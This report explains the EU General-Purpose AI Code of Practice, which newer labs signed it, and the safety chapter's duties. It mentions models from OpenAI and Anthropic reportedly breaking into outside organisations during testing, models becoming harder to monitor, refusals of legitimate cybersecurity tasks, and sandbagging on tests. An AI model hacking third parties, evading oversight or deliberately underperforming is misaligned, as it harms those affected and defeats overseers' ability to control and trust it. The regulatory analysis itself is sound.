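# Which newer AI labs signed the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and what their signatures show

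## The EU rules and what signing the code changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published on 10 July 2025. Signing it gives an AI developer an accepted way to show that it meets duties the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) already places on it. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A note under the list adds xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only one of the code's three chapters.

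Some of these companies are newer labs, which here means AI developers founded in 2023 or later. Mistral AI of Paris started in 2023 and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, in 2024. xAI is also a newer lab. OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) are not, although the Commission's enforcement has so far centred on them. Outsiders might learn more from a newer lab's signature than from Google's because the newer lab has a short record, but only to the extent that signing changes something. A lab that wants to sell in Europe has many obligations whether or not it signs.

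### Who has to comply, and with what

The AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model. The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any company, person or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Chatbot models are the obvious case, but the European Commission has explained that a model that works in a single medium, such as video, can also count if the medium is flexible enough. Makers of image generators cannot assume they are outside the Act. The European Commission noted in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

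Article 53 sets out every provider's duties, which the European Commission summarised in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release of July 2026. A provider must document its model and share the information with authorities and with the firms that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers. Labs that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

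Providers of the most capable models, known in the Act as general-purpose models with systemic risk, have additional duties, and the open-source exemption does not apply to these models. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay. According to the Commission, such harms include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, well before any release.

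In principle, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and it has a significant impact on the EU market. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would need roughly a month to perform that many at ordinary efficiency. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the number of users, scalability or access to tools.

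### What a signature does

Both articles are short and general, and they leave room for dispute over what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to turn the duties into concrete measures. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. According to the European Commission's general Q&A on the code, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part, and the experts worked through three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

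The code has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two cover obligations under Article 53 and apply to all providers. The third covers obligations under Article 55 and applies only to the few providers with a systemic-risk model. After the code was published, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was adequate. Signatories can therefore rely on it to show that they comply with these articles.

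A company signs the code with a form and an email. The form must name someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, and companies can sign before they release a model. According to the European Commission's FAQ on signing, the public list includes only signatories that agree to appear on it, so a lab's absence is good evidence, but not proof, that it has not signed.

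Articles 53 and 55 bind all labs equally, whether or not they signed the code, but signatories and non-signatories show compliance differently. A signatory can point to the code, and the Commission has said that it will focus on monitoring whether the signatory follows it. A lab that has not signed must show compliance by any other adequate means, report its measures to the AI Office, and explain why they are enough. The Commission suggests that the lab do this with a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the code. The AI Office may therefore use the code to assess even a lab that rejected it.

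The Commission warns that providers outside the code may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, over the whole life of a model, because the AI Office will understand less of what they are doing. There is no public count of these requests, so the warning can't be checked.

A lab that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to show compliance with that chapter's duties but keeps it for the others. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

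The listing of a full signatory, meaning a provider on the Commission's list with no stated restriction, is easier to misread. A provider that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may choose whether to sign the safety chapter. If it signs, the Commission expects it to specify which of its models will follow the chapter. The public list doesn't show whether such a provider signed the chapter or which models it covers, so an outsider cannot tell from the list alone whether a small lab has made any safety commitments.

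According to the Commission's FAQ, a provider may withdraw its signature at any time, with no notice period or penalty. A signature does not carry over to later versions of the code. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and if it changes, signatories will be invited to sign the new version.

A further limit is that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the Act. This appears among the code's own objectives, but neither of the Commission's FAQ pages covers it in detail. The Commission could in principle find that a lab followed the code and still fell short of Article 55. It could also find that a lab did not do what it said it did, though that depends heavily on checking the lab's claims. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil-society groups and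 several researchers complained that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and evaluation results.

Article 101, on fines, is the only part of the Act that gives code commitments a direct role in punishment. Under the version of 27 July 2026, published on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must take into account the commitments a provider made in a code of practice when it sets the amount of a fine. The article does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a lab that mostly kept its commitments pays less, but the wording does not prevent the Commission from holding a broken commitment against a lab.

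The commitments matter only once there is a fine to set. Article 101 gives four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, disobeying an order, and refusing access to a model for evaluation. Breaking the code is not one of them, so a signatory that ignores part of it risks a fine only if its conduct also falls under one of those grounds. In each case, the Commission has to find intent or negligence.

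### The timetable and the lenient first year

Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market have had to comply with the EU rules since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those rules, including through fines, began on 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but any model released since August 2025 has had to comply from the day of its release.

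For the year in between, the Commission offered some patience to signatories that do not carry out every commitment right after signing. Its two FAQ pages both say that the AI Office will assume good faith and help. The general Q&A, which the Commission last updated on 20 July 2026, also says that the AI Office will not consider these signatories to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The signing FAQ says only that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider the commitments broken.

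The word "necessarily" leaves the AI Office free to decide otherwise in a particular case. The larger difference is that the signing FAQ makes no promise about violations of the Act itself, which are what a lab can be fined for. The general Q&A limits its promise to the first year and says full enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The signing FAQ gives no end date and reads more like an allowance for work that takes time, with cybersecurity measures as its example.

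Both promises probably mattered less than they sound, because the Commission could not fine anyone, signatory or not, until August 2026. A signatory might have gained protection against a later fine for something it did or neglected during that first year, and "will not reproach" is a much better assurance of that than "not necessarily". No case has tested whether the Commission would fine a lab for conduct in that year, or whether a lab could hold the Commission to the wording of a web page.

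### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a lab does not have to deal with 27 national regulators over them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Before issuing an Article 93 order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding.

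Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any firm that turns over less than €500 million a year, so it matters more than the percentage for young companies. A lab with €50 million in sales could be fined up to 30 per cent of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep the actual fine proportionate.

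The European Commission's help desk for the Act calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. The AI Office first used those powers after three weeks, sending formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

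Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in a Euractiv interview published as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they guard against model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they handle copyright. The Commission had picked developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same figure of more than 30 for safety and training questions together, and reports that the companies are in the US, Europe and Asia. It is therefore unclear how many received safety questions.

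No public source establishes whether a newer lab was among the recipients. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, says the Commission declined to identify them. Euractiv asked Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta whether the Commission had been in touch and got no immediate reply from any of them.

The remaining evidence is circumstantial. In mid-2026, Maynard's tracker of training-data summaries in *EU AI Act training transparency* showed that neither Mistral nor xAI had filed one on the official template. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and so none from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, both founded in 2023. All four companies without summaries therefore look like the sort of developer Virkkunen said the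 Commission had written to. However, Cornelißen relays a report that the requests went mainly to firms with no informal contact with the AI Office, and a signatory such as Mistral may well have had such contact. Given how many newer labs lacked a summary, at least some probably received a letter, but only the Commission and the companies can say which.

An earlier warning did name two of them. In October 2025, *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025) argued that a Dutch privacy inquiry into election advice from chatbots had exposed apparent early violations of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The findings went to the Commission. This was a commentator's view of the legal risk, not an action by the AI Office.

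The Commission has questioned two companies by name, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during testing. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to three organisations. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from both. Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin a few days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an article by Euronews, the AI Office sent the requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk writes that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports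 that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The legal basis is uncertain, as Euronews had noted in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

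OpenAI and Anthropic are both full signatories. Signing did not prevent the AI Office from asking hard questions, and there was no reason to expect it to. Despite the Commission's warning to non-signers, a serious incident has so far drawn more visible attention from the regulator than the lack of a signature has.

### What weighs on a lab that is deciding

A newer lab that considers signing has pressures on it from several sides, and they are not equally strong for every lab.

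- Without a signature it has to design its own proof of compliance and defend it. Google can pay lawyers to do that. For a company with a few dozen employees and no compliance department, a ready-made set of measures is worth a lot.
- Each extra request for information costs time and carries some risk, because Article 101 also covers incomplete or misleading answers.
- The list of signatories is public. Business customers who build on a model depend on its documentation, and they can look up whether its maker has signed. Signatories also have a taskforce, with the AI Office in the chair, where they discuss how to apply the code.
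- The lenient first year was an inducement only for labs that signed before August 2026. A lab that signs now does so with the fining powers already in force.
- Against signing, the code is more specific than the Act. A lab that signs gives the AI Office a detailed text to check it against, where a lab outside can at least try to argue that something cheaper satisfies the law. A lab that objects to one chapter can leave it out and accept the harder route for those duties.
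- The right to withdraw makes signing cheaper, since a lab that regrets it can get out, though it would have to do so in view of the regulator.
- Everything depends on how seriously a lab takes the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the first months of enforcement would shape whether providers treat the code as a real compliance framework or as a gesture. If a lab expects no one to check, signing costs it almost nothing, and neither does refusing.

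## Newer labs listed as full signatories

On 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for model providers took effect, the European Commission announced the first companies to sign the code. Kroet (2025) put their number at about 26, and a copy of the Commission's list from 4 August has 26 names plus xAI. The Commission keeps the list on a web page with no record of earlier versions, so readers can find changes only by comparing saved copies.

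| Date of the copy | Names without a restriction | Change from the copy before |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined; re-inventa stood where Re-AuditIA had been |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight small organisations left; AI Studio Delta joined |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

xAI has its own note under the list in all four copies. The eight organisations on the European Commission's April list that had gone by August are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None of them was a well-known developer of large models.

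The Commission gives no reason for their departure on the page, and there seems to be no public explanation elsewhere. They may have withdrawn, or they may still be signatories that no longer want to be listed publicly. Perhaps more likely, the AI Office removed them while cleaning up the list. According to the Commission's signing FAQ, any "potential future provider" can sign, so an organisation with no model of its own could join in 2025. Eight departures in under four months, just before the Commission gained its power to fine, look more like one decision by the Commission than eight separate ones, though this is a guess from the timing.

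Two of the remaining 21, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, are certainly newer labs. A former Google DeepMind researcher and two people from Meta founded Mistral (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Pleias, a Paris firm that trains small language models on openly licensed text, is probably a third, since it released its first models in 2024. The founding dates of Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta are unconfirmed, so the list includes between two and six newer labs. Aleph Alpha and Cohere, which people often group with Mistral as challengers to the big American companies, both date from 2019.

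A news item that says a lab has "signed the EU code" could refer to either of two codes. The EU also has a code of practice on marking AI-generated content, and the European Commission names Mistral and Black Forest Labs among its signatories too. Meta also signed that code, although it did not sign the general-purpose one.

### Documentation for customers and the regulator

All full signatories accept the transparency and copyright chapters, whatever their models can do. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's text on an unofficial website. Alexander Zacherl was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter.

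The transparency chapter has a single commitment, to document each model. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must have recorded at least the information in the Model Documentation Form, a template that comes with the chapter. It may use the form or keep the same information in another format. It must update the documentation as the model changes and keep the older versions until ten years after the model's release, even if it has replaced the model by then.

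The form marks each item according to who may see it. Some items are for downstream providers, meaning firms that build the model into their own products. Others are for the AI Office or for national authorities, which must go through the AI Office to get them. The AI Office must request the information, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. Whoever receives the information must keep it confidential. The Act lists the computing power used for training among the items for the AI Office, but not among those for downstream providers. So a customer can have all the documentation it is entitled to and still not know whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

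Downstream providers can also ask for information beyond what the form contains if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet their own duties under the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless there are exceptional circumstances. This may be the most demanding part of the chapter for a small lab with many business customers, since each may ask for something different.

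A lab that modifies another company's model has to document only the modification. This reduces the documentation work for small firms that fine-tune existing models (train them further on a narrower set of data).

Researchers, journalists and the general public have no right to see the documentation. Signatories must publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it. Outsiders can check that the contact details exist, but they can't judge the quality of unpublished documentation.

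### Copyright rules for web crawlers and outputs

The copyright chapter builds on an exception in a 2019 EU directive, which lets anyone copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not expressly reserved that use. AI developers rely on this exception when they train models on web pages. The chapter turns the exception's conditions into rules for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically.

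A signatory's crawlers may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also avoid piracy sites. The chapter counts a site as one only if courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised it as a persistent and repeated infringer on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists. Labs therefore don't have to judge sites themselves, but the commitment does not cover a pirate library that no European authority has ruled on.

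Crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file where a website's owner marks the pages crawlers should leave alone. They must also respect other machine-readable reservations, such as metadata attached to a work, once a standards body has adopted the format or rightsholders use it widely. The second rule matters particularly for image models, because a photographer's pictures often end up on websites the photographer doesn't control, where only a mark on the picture itself can carry the reservation. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and give rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes.

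The remaining measures concern the lab's organisation and its models' outputs:

- The lab must put its copyright policy into a single document and assign people to carry it out. Publishing a summary is optional.
- It must take proportionate technical steps to stop its models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way.
- Its terms of use must prohibit infringing uses. For an open-source model, a warning in the documentation is enough.
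- Rightsholders must have a contact point and a way to complain electronically. The lab has to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, though it may ignore one that is plainly unfounded or that repeats an earlier complaint from the same rightsholder. Unlike downstream developers, rightsholders get no fixed number of days.

The drafters wanted these measures to be proportionate to a provider's size, with start-ups in mind, so a ten-person firm can do less than Google. They also left a gap for data that a lab gets from others. According to Covington's *AI Office publishes final version of the Code of Practice* (2025), an earlier draft would have required signatories to obtain adequate information about training content they had not crawled themselves, but the final version dropped this requirement. Copyright law still applies to a data set that a lab downloads or buys,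 but the crawler rules cover only crawlers that the lab runs or has others run on its behalf. A young lab that starts from ready-made data sets could follow every crawler rule while knowing very little about where its training data came from.

Covington also points out that following the chapter does not guarantee that a lab complies with copyright law. Neither chapter covers the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires from every provider, which the drafters treated as a separate, complementary duty. A lab can therefore follow the code fully without publishing the summary, the document from which the public would learn the most about a model's data.

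### The exemption for open-source models

The Act's exemption for open-source models also applies to the Code's transparency chapter. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) sets out the conditions. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's parameters (the numbers set during training, also known as weights) and information on its architecture and use. A licence that bars commercial use would not normally qualify.

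The exemption makes sense for a published model's size, structure and behavior, which outsiders can inspect or test themselves. They can learn much less about the training data from the weights, so the exemption removes the duty to document the part of a model that is hardest to reconstruct from outside.

The exemption does not cover the copyright chapter, so a small firm that releases all its models under open licences has in practice accepted only that chapter of the three. Pleias appears to be close to this position. It already trains on openly licensed text, so the copyright chapter probably changed little about how it works. Its signature is good evidence of the kind of company it already was, but weaker evidence that the code changed anything.

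### Mistral's signature and its largest models

In July 2025 Mistral asked the EU to postpone the rules and also said it would sign the code. Euronews (2025) reported on 10 July that the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, had asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". The request covered the duties for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models, the second of which the code is meant to explain. By 29 July, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had all announced that they would sign, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

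A company can want a law delayed and still choose the easiest way to comply once the law is clearly coming, so Mistral's signature is not evidence that it supports the timetable or the rules.

How much Mistral's signature covers depends on whether training its largest models took more than 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold. A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word). Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and the estimate counts only those. In Mistral Large 3, 41 billion of the 675 billion parameters are active, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*.

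| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | About 14 trillion | Presumed systemic risk, according to a Hugging Face guide |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | About 41 trillion | "General Purpose AI Model", according to Mistral |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 billion | About 34 trillion | Unclear |

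The Hugging Face guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, lists Large 2 with GPT-4o and Grok 4 as models above the threshold. The estimate is consistent with this. Meta trained its largest model of that summer on about 15 trillion tokens, and a similar amount would have put Large 2 over the threshold.

Mistral Large 3 is bigger and newer but could well fall below the systemic-risk threshold, because few of its parameters are active at a time. Reaching the threshold would have taken 41 trillion tokens of training data, an unusually large amount even at the end of 2025. Mistral classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" on its legal pages and does not mention systemic risk there. That classification is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it without the training figures.

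Large 4 may well be over the threshold of 10^25 operations, but the length of its main training run is unknown, so this can't be confirmed. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Each chip is roughly as fast as two and a half H100s, so the cluster would need about a month to reach the threshold at ordinary efficiency. Training runs for flagship models often last longer than that. Nolan reports that Mistral also put the model through three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the first preview, which adds to the total.

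If Large 4 falls below the threshold, its skill in cybersecurity would be the Commission's best argument for designating it anyway. Mistral ranks it among the top five models in the world on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. On one test in the index, which involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it, Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model. Its lead is partly due to refusals by other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which score near zero because they decline the task. The best closed models are well ahead in general coding. Nolan gives 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 on a test where Large 4 scored 41 per cent. The claim that Large 4 matches the most advanced models is therefore fairly strong in cybersecurity but weak in general coding.

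If Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, Mistral loses the open-source exemption for it and the safety chapter applies. Mistral would struggle to argue that it never accepted that chapter, which is optional only for providers that neither have such a model nor plan to build one. When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it said it was committed to building "the world's most capable models". Given that aim, and because Mistral is listed without restriction, its signature should cover all three chapters.

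As a signatory of the safety chapter, Mistral would need a Framework, its written account of how it handles systemic risks, and would have to send the AI Office a Model Report before release. It is unclear whether either document exists for Large 4. The Model Report could exist without the public knowing, because it goes to the AI Office and signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary.

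Mistral has publicly described some safety work on Large 4. Between opening a public preview on 6 October 2026 and releasing the weights on 29 October, it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Mistral reports that the final version refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, averaged over the relevant prompts from three public test sets, compared with about 95 per cent for the preview. It was sensible to test the model before releasing the weights, since Mistral can't take them back. However, the public already had access to the preview during the tests. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less, so the refusal rate is a fair measure only of Large 4 as Mistral released it.

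Mistral provides better documentation to customers than to the public. Its page for Large 3 offers a downloadable documentation package, and in its launch announcement Mistral directed customers to technical documentation on its AI Governance Hub. The code may not have required Mistral to give customers this documentation, because Large 3 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and could qualify for the open-source exemption.

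Mistral has said almost nothing about its training data. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's CRFM, a centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave the company zero for information on how it acquires data. The report quotes a Mistral help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, found the weights of Large 3 online but no training code and no information about the data for pre-training or fine-tuning.

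None of this breaks the code, since Mistral can keep its data documentation for the AI Office rather than publish it, and neither chapter covers the public training summary. Mistral may well have broken the Act, though, because it owed a summary for Large 3 from the day of release and Maynard's tracker showed none on the official template.

### Black Forest Labs and the safety chapter

Black Forest Labs joined the list between August 2025 and April 2026. The exact date is uncertain, partly because some signatories do not appear immediately, according to the European Commission.

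Its models generate images from text. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat such models as general-purpose if their training took more than 10^23 operations, one hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A leading image generator can reach that. The open-source exemption would cover only part of the company's range, since it has released some models under Apache 2.0 and others under licences that restrict commercial use. Both the transparency and copyright chapters would therefore apply to at least some of its models.

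The safety chapter probably does not apply to Black Forest Labs. Its FLUX.2 model, released in late 2025, has 32 billion parameters and uses about 4,000 tokens for a one-megapixel image. By the same rule of thumb as for Mistral, the company would have had to run about 13 billion such images through the model to reach 10^25 operations. That is conceivable but would be an enormous amount for an image model. FLUX.2 is also unlikely to meet the Act's underlying test of capability, since an image generator cannot write malware or plan an attack.

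The safety chapter therefore almost certainly does not bind Black Forest Labs, unless the company chose to sign it anyway. The public list would not show whether it did.

This limits what people who worry about image generators can learn from the signature. Two of the most common complaints about these models are that they copy artists' work and that people use them to make sexual images of others without consent. The copyright chapter addresses the first complaint with rules on crawling and infringing output, but neither of the two chapters that bind Black Forest Labs addresses the second. The separate code on AI-generated content helps people recognise fakes, which is useful against deception but does little for the person depicted. The company may have good safeguards against abuse, but signing the code isn't evidence of them.

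### Why the number of signatures misleads

In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the Act's systemic-risk duties, and gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. Even if there were 15 such providers and all of them had signed, at least six of the 21 names on the list would have no duty to follow the safety chapter. The real number is probably much higher. The list includes Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software firm, and neither is an obvious developer of frontier models.

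The total of 21 therefore counts the providers that accept the copyright chapter and, where the open-source exemption does not apply, the transparency chapter. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies can say how many also made safety commitments. Among the newer labs listed without a restriction, Mistral should have made them, Black Forest Labs probably hasn't, and little is known about the smallest firms. xAI's acceptance of the safety chapter is public because the Commission had to explain which part of the code xAI signed, so more is known about its safety commitments than about those of Black Forest Labs, which is listed as a full signatory.

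Published totals also seem to differ in whether they include xAI. In 2026 the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* put the number of signatories at 29, apparently the 28 names on the April list plus xAI. Comparing that figure with the 21 names on the European Commission's August list suggests a loss of eight, but the like-for-like fall was seven. None of the eight organisations that left was known for a frontier model, so the number of labs with safety commitments may not have changed.

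## What xAI agreed to by signing the safety chapter

The safety chapter is by far the longest part of the code, and it applies to some of xAI's models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists Grok 3 among the models above the systemic-risk threshold, so the Act's extra duties applied to xAI whether or not it signed.

The ten commitments in the text that Zacherl reproduces can be read as one procedure. A lab writes down how it will judge danger, tests its model, decides whether to go ahead and reports to the AI Office. When the model or its use changes, the lab goes back to an earlier step.

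### Writing the Framework

The lab starts with its Framework (Commitment 1), which centers on risk tiers, the levels of capability at which a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. The lab must define tiers it can measure, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The lab must also describe the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a tier, which the chapter does not. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, wrote the framework for an imaginary lab. A model reaches the tier for cyberattacks if it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. Before developing such a model, the lab would need security that stops most attackers from stealing its weights. Before releasing it, the lab would have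 to verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

A signatory must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives the AI Office some warning before such a model exists. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other labs, but the signatory must state its assumptions.

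The Framework also covers who is responsible for which risk, whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions, and when the lab will run quick checks during development. The lab chooses the points that trigger these checks and justifies its choices. In its November 2025 update, METR suggests a check at every doubling of effective computing power, after each stage of later training, and before the model gets new tools.

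The Framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals the lab's own rules require. The lab then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The lab must review the Framework every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if something has seriously undermined it. The review must cover any times the lab did not follow the Framework, and why. The lab must record a version number, a date and an explanation for every change.

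### Finding and measuring the risks

Next, the lab identifies the risks that its model could pose (Commitment 2). Four are compulsory:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers.

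The lab must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, which are relevant to xAI because its chatbot also generates pictures. But these and other risks count as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A lab could leave such images off its list by arguing that much weaker models can produce them too.

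For each risk on the list, the lab writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and analyses them (Commitment 3). It collects evidence that does not depend on the model, such as research papers and records of past incidents. It tests the model, works out how each scenario might unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

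Appendix 3 sets stricter rules for testing. Tests must be reproducible and accurate, and their results must hold outside the test environment. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario and use the tools that real users will have, so that they draw out the model's full abilities. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised a test.

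A testing team needs expertise in both evaluation and the risk being tested, for instance a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. It also needs enough computing power, engineering support and time. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

### Letting outsiders test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires the lab to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the lab financially or operationally and the lab can't control its conclusions. A testing firm that relied on one lab's contracts for its income would have trouble qualifying.

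Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any trade secrets they need to access. The lab must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. It may not store or analyse their inputs to the model or its outputs without their express permission.

A lab can skip external evaluation in two cases, one of which is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office.

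The exemption also covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the lab must not foresee it causing harm in a materially different way. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the whole procedure. The lab must also have a good understanding of how the reference model works and no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This part of the exemption helps with a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it should rarely help with a new flagship, which a lab releases because it scores higher.

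After release, the lab must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model so that they can look for problems it missed. Unless the same exemption applies, the evaluators must have access to:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, again with its chain of thought if available.

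The version with few safeguards is important because refusals hide what a model can do, and those abilities determine how much harm is possible if someone later gets around the refusals. xAI must publish suitable criteria for choosing evaluators, but the criteria and the number of evaluators can differ between the versions. For example, xAI could let many researchers test the ordinary model and only a few test the one with few safeguards.

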